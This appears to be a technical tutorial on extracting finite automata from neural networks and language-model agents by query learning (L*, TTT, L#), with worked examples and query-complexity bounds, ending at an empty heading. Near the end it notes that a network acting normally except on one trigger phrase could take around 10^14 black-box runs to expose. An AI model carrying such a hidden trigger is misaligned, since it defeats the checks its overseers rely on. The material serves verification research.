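# Extracting Checkable Specifications from Neural Policies by Query Learning

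## Policies, specifications and queries

Query learning is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how to identify an unknown rule by asking questions about it. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced its best-known algorithm, L*, which uses the answers to two kinds of question to reconstruct a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads symbols one at a time. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav first used a trained recurrent network as the unknown rule, and researchers have since used such algorithms to extract automata from neural networks. They hope to obtain a specification, which is a short, exact description of how the network decides that a computer can search for faults.

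### What a test score leaves open

A policy is a function $\pi: \Sigma^* \to O$ from the history of inputs so far to an output or action, where $\Sigma$ is the set of possible input symbols and $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all finite sequences of them. The outputs $O$ might be "accept" and "reject", or a list of tool calls. For a language model, as defined in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), they are probability distributions over the next symbol. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent built on a language model in much the same way, as something that takes a task description and a history of observations and returns a sequence of actions. The definition does not refer to weights, so two networks with different internals compute the same policy if they give the same output on every history.

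A test set covers very few of those histories, and usually ones that resemble the training data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly, because each of the million training strings satisfied both or neither. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to come after the opening bracket it matches, so it rejects ")(", which the counting rule accepts. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings that also satisfied both rules or neither.

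The researchers then tried 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. Some networks counted brackets and others checked nesting. A third, smaller group classified as good any string that began with an opening bracket. A network that used this rule everywhere would have failed on half of the ordinary bad strings, so these networks followed one rule on familiar strings and a cruder one on unfamiliar strings. An accurate description of them would have to include both rules.

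The rule a network learned depended on its depth, on weight decay (a training setting), and partly on the random seed. The setting is artificial because the experimenters planted the ambiguity, but the effect does not depend on the ambiguity being planted. *A 6 or a 9? (2025)* cites D'Amour and colleagues' observation that repeating a training run with only the seed changed can yield models with identical test performance but significantly different behavior.

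### What the network does and what it should do

A descriptive specification states precisely what a policy does, for example "accepts exactly the strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets". A requirement states a property that the policy ought to satisfy, in a form a machine can check, for example "rejects every string in which a closing bracket comes before its partner". The counting networks fit this description but violate this requirement. Extraction by queries produces only descriptions, so somebody has to supply the requirement separately.

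Stating formally what a network should do is often hard, and even a perfect extraction method would not change that. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that should recognize dogs. Defining mathematically which pictures show a dog is about as hard as the original problem, and anyone who managed it would probably not need the network. Other properties are easier to formalize, such as the requirement that small changes to an image should not entirely change its label. For agents, the usual form is a formula in temporal logic, a notation for "always", "before" and "eventually". Dantas and colleagues mention the constraint that authentication must precede data access. Their survey also reports that language models do badly at writing formal specifications. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from English into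 a formal planning language had the right meaning.

For a machine to check a specification, the specification must be precise enough to determine the output on every history it covers. "The network checks brackets" is too vague for this. The specification must also be finite, which rules out an infinite table of inputs and outputs. Finally, there must be a decision procedure for the questions people want to ask about it, meaning an algorithm that always stops with the right answer.

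A network's weights are precise and finite, but in general they lack a decision procedure. Bollig presents a specification language with decidable questions for feed-forward networks, which take an input of fixed size. For recurrent networks, which read sequences of any length, he covers an undecidability result: no algorithm can determine, for every such network, whether it accepts any sequence. Real computers store numbers in finitely many bits, so a recurrent network running on one is technically a finite automaton. However, even a small network with 50 internal values of 32 bits each has up to $2^{1600}$ states, too many for any procedure to visit one by one.

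### Words, languages and automata

The alphabet $\Sigma$ is a finite set of symbols. A word is a finite, possibly empty sequence of these symbols, and a language is any set of words. A policy that only accepts or rejects therefore defines a language, the set of histories it accepts.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states $Q$, the alphabet $\Sigma$, a transition function $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$, a start state $q_0$ and a set $F$ of accepting states. It starts in $q_0$, reads a word one symbol at a time, changes state according to $\delta$, and accepts the word if it ends in a state in $F$. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the words in it.

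For example, a records system might have the alphabet *login*, *read*, *logout* and a policy that accepts a session as long as nobody has read a record while logged out. A diagram of this policy has three circles in a row, labeled Breach, Out and In from left to right. Every session starts at Out. An arrow for *login* leads from Out to In, and an arrow for *logout* leads back. An arrow for *read* leads from Out to Breach. The remaining arrows are loops, for *logout* at Out, for *login* and *read* at In, and for all three symbols at Breach, so no session leaves Breach. The policy accepts sessions that end at Out or In and rejects those that end at Breach. The session *login, read, logout, read* passes through In, In and Out and ends at Breach.

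A Moore machine is like a DFA, but each state has an output instead of an accept-or-reject mark. In this example, the outputs might be "show the login page" for Out, "show the records" for In and "lock the account" for Breach. A DFA is a Moore machine with two possible outputs. Moore machines are the natural way to describe policies that choose among several actions.

We can easily check whether a DFA accepts any word by following the arrows from the start state to see whether they reach an accepting state. To compare two DFAs, we run them side by side and look for a reachable pair of states where one accepts and the other rejects. If the DFAs have $n$ and $m$ states, there are at most $nm$ pairs, so the search always ends. If the DFAs differ, the search produces a word that one accepts and the other rejects.

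### When two histories share a state

A network does not come with circles and arrows, so it is not obvious what its "states" would be. John Myhill and Anil Nerode supplied a definition in the 1950s that refers only to inputs and outputs. Two histories $u$ and $v$ are equivalent for a language $L$ if no continuation tells them apart:

$$u \sim v \iff \text{for every } w \in \Sigma^*:\ (uw \in L \Leftrightarrow vw \in L).$$

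In the records system, *login* and *login, read, read* are equivalent because they get the same verdict whatever actions follow. The empty history and *login* are not equivalent, because adding *read* to each gives a session that is rejected in the first case and accepted in the second. The Myhill-Nerode theorem states that a language is regular exactly when this relation divides all histories into finitely many classes, and that the smallest DFA for the language has one state per class. The same relation can be defined for a Moore machine using outputs instead of verdicts. A state then represents only what still affects future behavior, and one can look for states using queries about input sequences alone.

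The theorem also shows that no DFA captures the nesting rule for strings of every length. After $n$ opening brackets a string needs $n$ closing ones, so the histories "(", "((", "(((" and so on fall into infinitely many different classes. The same is true of the counting rule. An automaton extracted from a bracket network can therefore be right only up to some depth. For strings of at most 40 brackets, 22 states suffice for nesting: one for each depth from 0 to 20 and one for rejection.

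Looking one symbol ahead is a poor test because the continuation that separates two histories can be long. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. With 1,000 rows, a device that picks columns at random, without information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. In their example of two different boards, the shortest sequence of moves that separates the boards has length 4, while roughly $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of length 29 do not separate them.

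They then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, counting a turn as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%. Nearly 100% of the turns the models ranked first were legal. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the models often allowed different continuations. The true street map would score 1.0 on a measure of this consistency, while the three models scored 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50, depending on the kind of routes in their training data. This inconsistency can make routes fail after a detour. Forcing the model trained on shortest paths to take its lowest-ranked legal turn at 1% of the steps cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 66%.

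In this experiment, the correct automaton was known in advance, and the score measured the distance from it. Someone extracting a model has no such reference, because the target is the network's own policy, including its wrong turns. An automaton for the true map with destinations needs about 21 million states (4,580 intersections, squared). If the network distinguishes histories that are equivalent on the map, an automaton for its policy needs even more states, and no finite number may be enough.

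### Learning by asking

In exact learning, as Angluin (1988) defines it in *Queries and Concept Learning*, the learner must halt with a single guess that matches the target exactly. With a membership query, the learner asks whether one input belongs to the target set. With an equivalence query, it asks whether a hypothesis is correct on every input. If the hypothesis is wrong, the answer includes a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis and the target disagree.

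Her example comes from poker, where the target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. A membership query consists of two particular hands. For a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, the answer is no. An equivalence query might be the hypothesis "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". This is wrong, and the same two hands can serve as the counterexample, since they fit the hypothesis but the twos lose. The learner cannot choose which counterexample it gets, so a correct algorithm must succeed with any of them.

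The teacher is whatever answers the queries, and Angluin called one that can answer both membership and equivalence queries a minimally adequate teacher. In the version for automata, which the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe, the learner knows the alphabet beforehand and its hypotheses are DFAs. Membership queries alone can't identify the language, because any finite list of answers fits infinitely many regular languages. With equivalence queries alone, a learner could eventually find the right DFA by proposing every DFA in turn, but *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* cites a proof that no learner using only equivalence queries can learn the regular languages in polynomial time. L* learns them in polynomial time by using both kinds of query.

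Most machine learning works from random examples instead, and its standard theory promises less. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the definition. Examples $x$ arrive from some probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$, each labeled by the target $f$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner must produce a hypothesis $h$ with

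$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \varepsilon.$$

He explains that demanding exactness here would be unreasonable, because ruling out very rare cases could require seeing every possible input. The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that supplied the examples. Under the bracket networks' training distribution, the counting rule and the nesting rule disagree with probability zero, so each approximates the other perfectly. In exact learning, the single string ")(" is enough to rule out one of them.

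Logs of past behavior provide even less information, since they show what a system did and never what it would not do. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build automata from the recorded runs of language-model agents in twelve public datasets and get compact machines of 7 to 43 states. They acknowledge that, by a 1967 result of Gold, positive examples alone cannot identify the automaton that generated them. Their method merges all histories that end in the same action, so an agent that has searched, edited a file and searched again ends up in the same state as one that has only searched, whether or not the two would go on to behave alike. This may well be good enough for predicting the next step. To describe the policy, the method would need the Myhill-Nerode test, which requires queries that no log contains.

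### What the teacher can see

How well someone can act as the teacher depends on their access to the network. Black-box access, which means submitting inputs and seeing outputs, is enough to answer membership queries by running the network on the word and reading off the result. This takes little time or compute for a small classifier, but may take more for an agent. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples (2026)* points out that nobody can query an agent thousands of times while it operates live software, and proposes a method that needs only 2 to 10 recorded runs.

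Hidden-state access adds the network's internal activation vectors. In a recurrent network, the vector after each symbol contains everything the network retains of the past, so two histories that produce the same vector must be Myhill-Nerode equivalent. Histories with different vectors may also be equivalent, because the network may behave identically after both on every continuation. Internal evidence can also mislead about how a network works. Li and colleagues could predict which bracket rule a network would follow on unusual strings from its attention patterns on ordinary ones. The most common of these patterns predicted the nesting rule, yet when they disabled attention in networks with that pattern, the networks followed the rule more often, so the pattern had been working against the rule it predicted.

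Neither kind of access provides an answer to an equivalence query, because a network maps one history to one output and cannot take in an automaton and return a word on which the two differ. Trying all words is infeasible even with a cap on length. There are about 2.2 trillion bracket strings of up to 40 symbols, and more than $10^{19}$ sessions of length 40 over the three-symbol alphabet of the records system. Without a cap, if the learner proposes the automaton that rejects everything, the equivalence query amounts to whether the network accepts any word, which for recurrent networks is the undecidable problem in Bollig's notes. The teacher therefore has to replace the equivalence query with a search for counterexamples, and a search that finds none does not establish that the hypothesis is correct.

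## How the L* algorithm builds an automaton from answers

L* builds a DFA by finding histories that must lead to different states. To find all the states of the smallest DFA, it needs one history from each Myhill-Nerode class. It can't try every continuation, so it tries a few and assumes two histories lead to the same state until some continuation gives different answers for them.

### The observation table

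*Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (Fisman, 2018) introduces the method with an infinite table. It has a row for every history $u$ and a column for every continuation $v$, and each cell holds the answer to the membership query $uv$. Equivalent histories have identical rows, so the table for a regular language has only finitely many different rows, each corresponding to a state of the automaton. Any two different rows differ in at least one column, so a finite set of columns is enough to distinguish all the states. L* searches for such a set.

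The observation table is the finite part that the learner has filled in so far. Its columns are the test suffixes $T$. Its rows are the access words $Q$, which are histories that lead to different states, and every one-symbol extension of an access word. $Q$ and $T$ both start with only the empty word $\varepsilon$. The column for $\varepsilon$ records whether each row's history is itself acceptable.

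A table is closed if every extension has the same row as some access word. An extension with a new row leads to a state that the learner has not listed yet, so the learner makes it an access word and adds its extensions to the table. From a closed table the learner can read off a hypothesis:

- The states are the access words, and $\varepsilon$ is the start state.
- A state is accepting if its answer in column $\varepsilon$ is yes.
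- From state $q$, the symbol $\sigma$ leads to the access word that has the same row as $q\sigma$.

The last rule needs exactly one matching access word. Closedness guarantees at least one. The algorithm in the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* guarantees at most one by never adding an access word with the same row as an existing one. Angluin's original algorithm permits such duplicates but requires the table to be consistent, meaning that if two access words have the same row, their extensions by any symbol must also have the same row. If $u$ and $v$ have the same row but $u\sigma$ and $v\sigma$ get different answers with the suffix $t$, the learner adds $\sigma t$ to the test suffixes, and the new column separates $u$ from $v$.

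### Approvals and payments

Suppose a toy agent reads a log of approvals ($a$) and payments ($p$) and decides whether the log is acceptable. Its rule, which the learner does not know, is that there must be at least one approval before the first payment and between any two payments. Two approvals in a row therefore permit only one payment, so $aap$ is acceptable and $aapp$ is not.

The learner first asks about $\varepsilon$, $a$ and $p$ and gets the answers yes, yes and no. The row of $p$ doesn't match the row of any access word, so the learner makes $p$ an access word and asks about its extensions $pa$ and $pp$. Both answers are no, because a later approval does not make an unapproved payment valid. The table is now closed.

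| Row | Role | $\varepsilon$ | Same row as |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | access word | yes | |
| $p$ | access word | no | |
| $a$ | extension | yes | $\varepsilon$ |
| $pa$ | extension | no | $p$ |
| $pp$ | extension | no | $p$ |

This gives a hypothesis with two states. It stays in the accepting state $\varepsilon$ while it reads approvals, moves to the rejecting state $p$ at the first payment, and stays there, so it forbids all payments. The hypothesis fits all five answers, but the teacher responds to the equivalence query with the counterexample $ap$.

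The learner now finds where the hypothesis goes wrong on $ap$. It replaces the prefix that the hypothesis has read with the access word of the state reached, and asks about the resulting word. Before the first symbol, the word is still $ap$, and the answer is yes. After $a$, the hypothesis is in state $\varepsilon$, so the word becomes $\varepsilon p = p$, and the answer is no. The answers for $a$ and $\varepsilon$ therefore differ when $p$ follows, although both lead to the same state in the hypothesis. The learner adds $a$ to the access words and $p$ to the test suffixes, and fills in the missing cells.

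| Row | Role | $\varepsilon$ | $p$ | Same row as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | access word | yes | no | |
| $a$ | access word | yes | yes | |
| $p$ | access word | no | no | |
| $aa$ | extension | yes | yes | $a$ |
| $ap$ | extension | yes | no | $\varepsilon$ |
| $pa$ | extension | no | no | $p$ |
| $pp$ | extension | no | no | $p$ |

The table is closed again, and its three states can be called No approval ($\varepsilon$), Approved ($a$) and Breach ($p$). An approval leads from No approval to Approved, where further approvals change nothing and a payment leads back to No approval. A payment in No approval leads to Breach, which has no exit. This automaton matches the agent's rule, so the answer to the second equivalence query is yes. The second table has 14 cells, but $p$, $ap$ and $pp$ each fill two of them, so the whole run takes 11 distinct membership queries and 2 equivalence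 queries.

Angluin's original version needs 14 membership queries here. As Fisman explains, it adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the rows, so $a$ and $ap$ become access words. The rows of $\varepsilon$ and $a$ are then identical while those of $p$ and $ap$ differ, and this inconsistency produces the same test suffix $p$. The extra access word $ap$ requires three more queries: $apa$, $apap$ and $appp$.

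The 11 answers fit more than one rule, since an agent that lets approvals stack would give the same answers. The learner never asked about $aapp$, the shortest run on which the two agents differ. The automaton rejects $aapp$ only because $a$ and $aa$ have the same row in a two-column table. The equivalence query is needed to confirm that this guess was right.

### Why the result is the smallest correct DFA

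Any two access words have different rows, so for any two states of a hypothesis, the table contains a test suffix that gets a yes after one and a no after the other. In the example, the column $\varepsilon$ separates Breach from the other states, and the column $p$ separates Approved from No approval. Two words that lead to the same state of a correct DFA get the same answer with every suffix, so the access words must all lead to different states. Every correct DFA therefore has at least as many states as the hypothesis, and a hypothesis that the teacher confirms is a smallest correct DFA.

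The same argument shows that L* stops. Each counterexample leads to at least one new access word, and L* can never have more access words than the smallest DFA has states. Fisman also shows that a closed table with that many different access words always gives the right DFA, whatever its columns are. Someone who knew in advance that three states suffice could have skipped the second equivalence query, but nobody knows how many states are needed for a neural network.

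If the target is not regular, L* may never terminate. An agent that let approvals stack without limit would have to count, like the bracket networks, and a perfect teacher could refute every DFA the learner proposed. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (Wissmann, 2026) compares this to guessing a number when the reply is always "too low". It also gives a computer-checked proof that no learner can succeed with polynomially many queries if equivalence queries return only yes or no, without a counterexample.

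When the teacher is a neural network, L* bases every separate state on concrete inputs to the network. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) contrasts L* with older methods that first divide the network's activation vectors into regions and then turn the regions into states. A bad division can produce states that correspond to no difference in the network's behavior.

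This guarantee covers only differences between histories. A transition is based on weaker evidence, that no test so far has separated two histories. If the search misses a counterexample, the extracted automaton can have too few states but not too many.

L* assumes that the answers it receives are reliable. *The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014), which presents a successor to L*, lists what such learners require: a known set of inputs, observable responses, deterministic behavior, and a way to reset the system so that one query does not affect the next. A classifier with fixed weights meets these conditions if it is reset before each word. If the teacher is noisy, a single wrong answer can lead the learner to add a state that the target system does not have.

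Nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible next states, can be exponentially smaller than the smallest DFA for the same language, and Fisman describes variants of L* that learn some of them. The advantage of DFAs is that the smallest one is unique up to the names of its states, so two correct learners must end up with the same one.

### Long counterexamples

The counterexample $ap$ offered only one place to look for the error. A longer counterexample $w = w_1 \dots w_m$ offers many. Let $q_i$ be the access word of the state that the hypothesis reaches after $i$ symbols, and consider the membership queries

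$$q_i\, w_{i+1} \dots w_m \qquad \text{for } i = 0, 1, \dots, m.$$

For $i = 0$, the query is $w$ itself, so the answer is the target's output on $w$. For $i = m$, the query is $q_m$, and the answer is the hypothesis's output on $w$. These outputs differ because $w$ is a counterexample, so the answer must change between some $i-1$ and $i$. The suffix $w_{i+1} \dots w_m$ therefore separates $q_{i-1}w_i$ from $q_i$, which the hypothesis had merged into one state. The learner adds $q_{i-1}w_i$ to the access words and the suffix to the columns.

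Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire noticed in 1993 that the learner does not need to ask all these queries. *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* (Isberner and Steffen, 2014) reduces the task to finding two neighboring elements that differ in a sequence of zeros and ones that starts with 0 and ends with 1. Binary search does this by looking at the middle element and keeping the half whose ends differ. The sequence may change several times, but any change will do. A counterexample of 1,000 symbols takes about 10 queries.

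If the teacher had returned $apapapap$ instead of $ap$, the learner would check $i = 4$, $i = 2$, then $i = 1$, get a no each time, and conclude that the error lies at the first symbol. Angluin's original version would add all prefixes of this word as rows, and a variant by Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli would add all its suffixes as columns. Rivest and Schapire's method would add one row label, $a$, and one column, $papapap$.

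A learner can sometimes use one counterexample to correct its hypothesis more than once. In an example from *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, the target accepts words in which the number of $b$'s leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The learner's first hypothesis rejects every word. Its second has one more state but still rejects every word, so $bbb$ is a counterexample to both. A learner that checks each new hypothesis against the answers it already has finds such errors without another equivalence query.

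### Discrimination trees and TTT

The table needs an answer in every cell, and many of these answers are unnecessary. In the example, the query $pp$ alone shows that $pp$ leads to Breach, since the other two states are accepting. The learner still queries $ppp$ to fill the cell. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table with a discrimination tree, whose inner nodes are test suffixes and whose leaves are states. To find the state for a history, the learner starts at the root. At each inner node, it queries the history followed by that node's suffix and takes the yes or no branch, until it reaches a leaf.

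For the approval agent, the root has the suffix $\varepsilon$. Its no-branch leads to Breach, and its yes-branch leads to a second node with the suffix $p$. From there, the no-branch leads to No approval and the yes-branch to Approved. Placing $aa$ requires the queries $aa$ and $aap$, while placing $pp$ requires only $pp$. The learner never queries $pap$ or $ppp$, so it needs 9 membership queries instead of 11.

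The tree does not solve the problem of long suffixes. After the counterexample $apapapap$, its second node would contain $papapap$, though $p$ would do. The learner would then add seven symbols instead of one to every history that reaches this node. Isberner and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse when counterexamples come from monitoring a running system. In their example, users can write to a file only if someone has changed its access mode before opening it. A learner that has not learned this rule may get a trace in which users open, read and close the file several times, change the mode, open, read and close it several more times, and finally write. Only changing the mode, opening and writing matter, but the irrelevant actions come both before and after the mode change, so the learner keeps some of them whether it stores the beginning of the trace or the end.

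Their algorithm, TTT, first puts the long suffix into the tree as a temporary entry, then replaces it with a new suffix made by putting one symbol in front of a suffix that is already final. In the approval example, putting $p$ in front of $\varepsilon$ gives $p$, which replaces $papapap$. After processing a long counterexample, TTT stores the same data as if the teacher had returned the shortest version. According to Fisman, TTT outperforms the other variants of L* in practice. *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025), which describes an open-source library of such algorithms, presents two further developments, $L^\lambda$ and TTT$^\lambda$, that also avoid redundant access words and suffixes.

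### Apartness and L#

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduces L# (pronounced "L sharp"), an algorithm that stores all answers in an observation tree instead of a table or discrimination tree. Each node in the tree is a history and each edge is a symbol. Two nodes are apart if the tree contains a continuation, called a witness, that produced different outputs after them. In the approval example, $\varepsilon$ and $a$ are apart with witness $p$. Further queries cannot undo apartness, because it is a proven difference.

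The learner keeps a basis of nodes that are all apart from one another, which are the states it is sure of. The nodes one symbol beyond the basis form the frontier. The learner then applies four rules in any order until it is done:

- If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it joins the basis.
- If a basis node lacks an extension by some symbol, the learner asks for it.
- If a frontier node could still be either of two basis nodes, the learner takes a witness that separates those two and runs it after the frontier node.
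- If every basis node has all its extensions and no frontier node is apart from the whole basis, the learner builds a hypothesis, compares it with the tree, and submits it as an equivalence query if they agree.

The third rule always makes progress. To find which state $aa$ reaches, the learner appends the witness $p$ and queries $aap$. The answer is yes, which rules out No approval; a no would have ruled out Approved. Every query L# makes therefore adds information. L# can reduce the number of queries further by choosing each symbol based on the outputs so far. In one example with five known states, a single adaptive query identifies a frontier node, where fixed witnesses would need at least two queries.

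Vaandrager and colleagues tested L# on models of the SSH, TCP and TLS network protocols and of bank cards, with up to 66 states. It needed between one and four queries per transition. The adaptive version was among the fastest algorithms on every model, and L* with Rivest and Schapire's binary search was the slowest at learning when the search for counterexamples was excluded. The differences nearly vanished when the researchers also counted the inputs used in that search, which made up most of the total. A more efficient learner therefore helps little if equivalence queries use most of the inputs. Memory limits also caused L# to fail on a system with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, for which the observation tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

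### Using prior knowledge about errors

Four of the 11 queries in the approval example ($pa$, $pp$, $pap$ and $ppp$) only confirm that a run in breach stays in breach. A learner with this fact built in would need only 7 queries. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) adds this kind of knowledge to L#, for systems in which every output after an error is also an error, as happens once a network connection closes. The learner stops each query at the first error. It can also use a reference, which is a DFA that describes which inputs should be free of errors. A reference is sound if every word it rejects produces an error, and complete if it rejects every word that produces one.

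A reference can greatly reduce the number of input symbols the learner needs. With a sound and complete reference, the learner identified a 115-state component of a chip-making machine using 8,368 input symbols on average, including those for testing hypotheses. Ordinary L# had found only 27 states when it reached its limit of a million symbols. Given only the fact that errors persist, the learner found 73. But the researchers extracted the complete reference from the finished model, and they acknowledge that nobody could realistically obtain one for such a machine. For the TLS protocol, they wrote sound references by hand from the public standard, and these always reduced the number of symbols needed. References that ChatGPT-5 wrote from the same standard, which the learner used only as hints, usually made little difference.

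A wrong reference does more harm than no reference. The learner that treated the reference as sound returned a wrong model in 55.6% of runs when the researchers redirected four transitions in a correct TLS reference, and in 87.1% of runs when the reference was inferred from logs. The learner that used references only as hints returned no wrong models.

This risk is serious when describing a neural network, because prior knowledge usually comes from documents about what the system should do. If a reference rules out payments without approval, a learner that relies on it never queries whether the network accepts one. The learner records the requirement as the network's behavior, which hides the violation that the extraction was supposed to find. Even the persistence of errors is an assumption here, since a trained network can reject $p$ and still accept $pa$.

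### Teachers that answer "don't care"

The teacher can answer "don't care" for histories whose verdict does not matter, for example because they can't occur. The learner then looks for a separating automaton, a DFA that accepts every word in one set, rejects every word in another, and may accept or reject any other word. Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, give the example of an online store that crashes whenever a customer adds an item to the cart twice and then removes it. A DFA that accepts exactly the crashing inputs has 20 states, because it must also track matters such as logging in and out. If the teacher answers "don't care" for invalid inputs, the learner finds a much smaller DFA that shows only the bug.

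However, the automaton's output on the remaining words is meaningless. In another of their examples, the DFA must accept words with an even number of $a$'s and an even number of $b$'s, and reject words of odd length. Learning the first set exactly takes four states. A two-state DFA can separate the sets by checking whether the length is even, but it also accepts $ab$, which is in neither set. Such an automaton therefore describes a policy only on words in the two sets.

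Finding the smallest separating automaton is also computationally hard. The algorithm passes the observation tree to a constraint solver, which looks for a DFA with a given number of states that fits all the answers, and in the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially. Laumen and colleagues tested it on 1,900 benchmarks derived from random DFAs with 4 to 23 states. It solved 1,805 within 200 seconds each, while an earlier algorithm based on L* solved 1,073. The researchers also learned descriptions of bugs in industrial control software. In one case, the new algorithm cut the time from 18,824 seconds to 75 and the description from nine states to four. In another, it took 414 seconds instead of 161 and returned six states instead of four, although it should always find the smallest automaton. They attribute such cases to the teacher, which used randomized tests and could accept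 a DFA that was too small because it missed a counterexample.

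## How many queries exact learning needs

The cost of L* depends on three numbers: the number $n$ of states in the smallest correct DFA, the number $k$ of symbols in the alphabet, and the length $m$ of the longest counterexample the teacher returns. With Rivest and Schapire's binary search, the learner needs at most $n$ equivalence queries and on the order of

$$kn^2 + n\log m$$

membership queries. These are modest numbers for a small automaton. But the bound is useful only if the network's behavior matches an automaton with few states, and it counts each search for a counterexample as one query, however long the search takes.

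### Where the terms come from

The learner starts with one access word, and each counterexample adds at least one more. There can be at most $n$ access words, so the teacher can refute at most $n-1$ hypotheses before answering yes to the last equivalence query.

Most membership queries fill the observation table. Its rows are the empty word and the $k$ extensions of each access word, so it has at most $kn+1$ rows. It starts with one column and gains one per counterexample, so it has at most $n$ columns. The table therefore has at most $n(kn+1)$ cells, which gives the $kn^2$ term. Processing each counterexample takes about $\log_2 m$ more queries, which gives the $n \log m$ term. For the approval agent, the learner filled 14 cells, and the limit is 21.

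Wissmann gives a computer-checked bound for L#, without hidden constants. Queries of both kinds together number at most

$$(k+1)\,n\,(n+1) + (n+1)\lceil \log_2 m\rceil + 1.$$

The bound is for Mealy machines, which have an output on each transition instead of each state, but any DFA can be rewritten as a Mealy machine without extra states. For the 22-state automaton that checks nesting in strings of up to 40 brackets, the bound is 1,657 queries if no counterexample is longer than 40 symbols, compared with 2.2 trillion possible strings.

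A polynomial number of queries can still be too many. The Manhattan street map with destinations needs about 21 million states, so $n^2$ alone is about $4.4 \times 10^{14}$. At a million queries per second, $n^2$ queries would take 14 years.

Counting queries also understates the effect of long counterexamples, because a network takes longer to read a longer word. According to *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, 2023), the fastest algorithms use on the order of $kmn^2 + mn\log m$ input symbols in total. Doubling $m$ adds only about one query per counterexample, but it can double the number of symbols the network has to read.

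### How much a better algorithm could save

Kruger and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve much on the $kn^2$ term in the worst case. Their proof uses machines whose $n$ states form a row. Reading $a$ moves the machine one step along the row, and the machine outputs 1 only when it reads $b$ in the second-to-last state. In the first half of the row, reading any symbol other than $a$ sends the machine to an unknown state in the second half. To find that state, the learner has to guess it, input enough $a$'s to get from there to the second-to-last state, and then input $b$. An output of 1 confirms the guess, but a 0 rules out only the guessed state.

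There are $(k-1)\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ such jumps, each with $\lceil n/2\rceil$ possible landing places. In the worst case the learner must rule out all but one of them, unless a counterexample reveals the answer. If $M$ is the number of membership queries and $E$ the number of refuted equivalence queries, then

$$M + \left(\lceil n/2\rceil - 1\right)E \;\geq\; (k-1)\lfloor n/2\rfloor\left(\lceil n/2\rceil-1\right).$$

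In this family, one equivalence query can therefore replace about $n/2$ membership queries. For 100 states and 10 symbols, the right-hand side is 22,050, compared with 5,625 under the earlier bound of Balcázar and colleagues. The $kn^2$ term of the upper bound is 100,000, which is less than five times 22,050.

For L#, the $n \log m$ term is unavoidable too. Whether another algorithm could avoid it was an open problem in the 1990s, and Kruger and colleagues did not resolve it. They also constructed machines for which L# needs all $n-1$ refuted hypotheses, by giving each state its own identifying symbol that nothing leads the learner to try in other states.

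Real systems are often easier to learn. In half of 46 models of network protocols and bank cards, a single input separates any two states, and in more than two thirds, at most two inputs do. Kruger and colleagues use this in a variant of L# that makes no equivalence queries. It tries every sequence of $h+1$ inputs from each state it has found, and it is correct if sequences of length $h$ can separate all states. However, it needs up to $nk^{h+1}$ queries, which they consider infeasible for $h$ above 3. In the bracket automaton, only 20 closing brackets in a row distinguish a depth of 20 from rejection, so the variant would need between 24 and 46 million queries for 22 states.

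### One secret word

Suppose a network accepts exactly one word of ten letters over the 26-letter alphabet. Its smallest DFA has 12 states: one for each number of correct letters from 0 to 10, and one for rejection. A learner with only membership queries has to guess the word. Each negative answer rules out only one candidate, so confirming that a network accepts no ten-letter word would take all $26^{10}$ queries, about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$. At a million queries per second, this takes four and a half years. Angluin (1990) points out in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that knowing a limit on the number of states does not help.

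Equivalence queries make the same problem easy. The learner proposes the DFA that rejects everything, and the only possible counterexample is the secret word. If later counterexamples are no longer than ten letters, the table and the binary searches need at most 3,800 membership queries in total.

The equivalence query saves this work only if the teacher has a faster way to find the secret word than the learner had, and a teacher with only black-box access to the network does not. If a network behaves normally except on one trigger phrase, L* still needs at most $n$ equivalence queries, but answering one of them could take $10^{14}$ runs of the network. The polynomial bounds for L* therefore reflect the total computation needed for extraction only when counterexamples take little computation to find.

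### Counterexamples without membership queries

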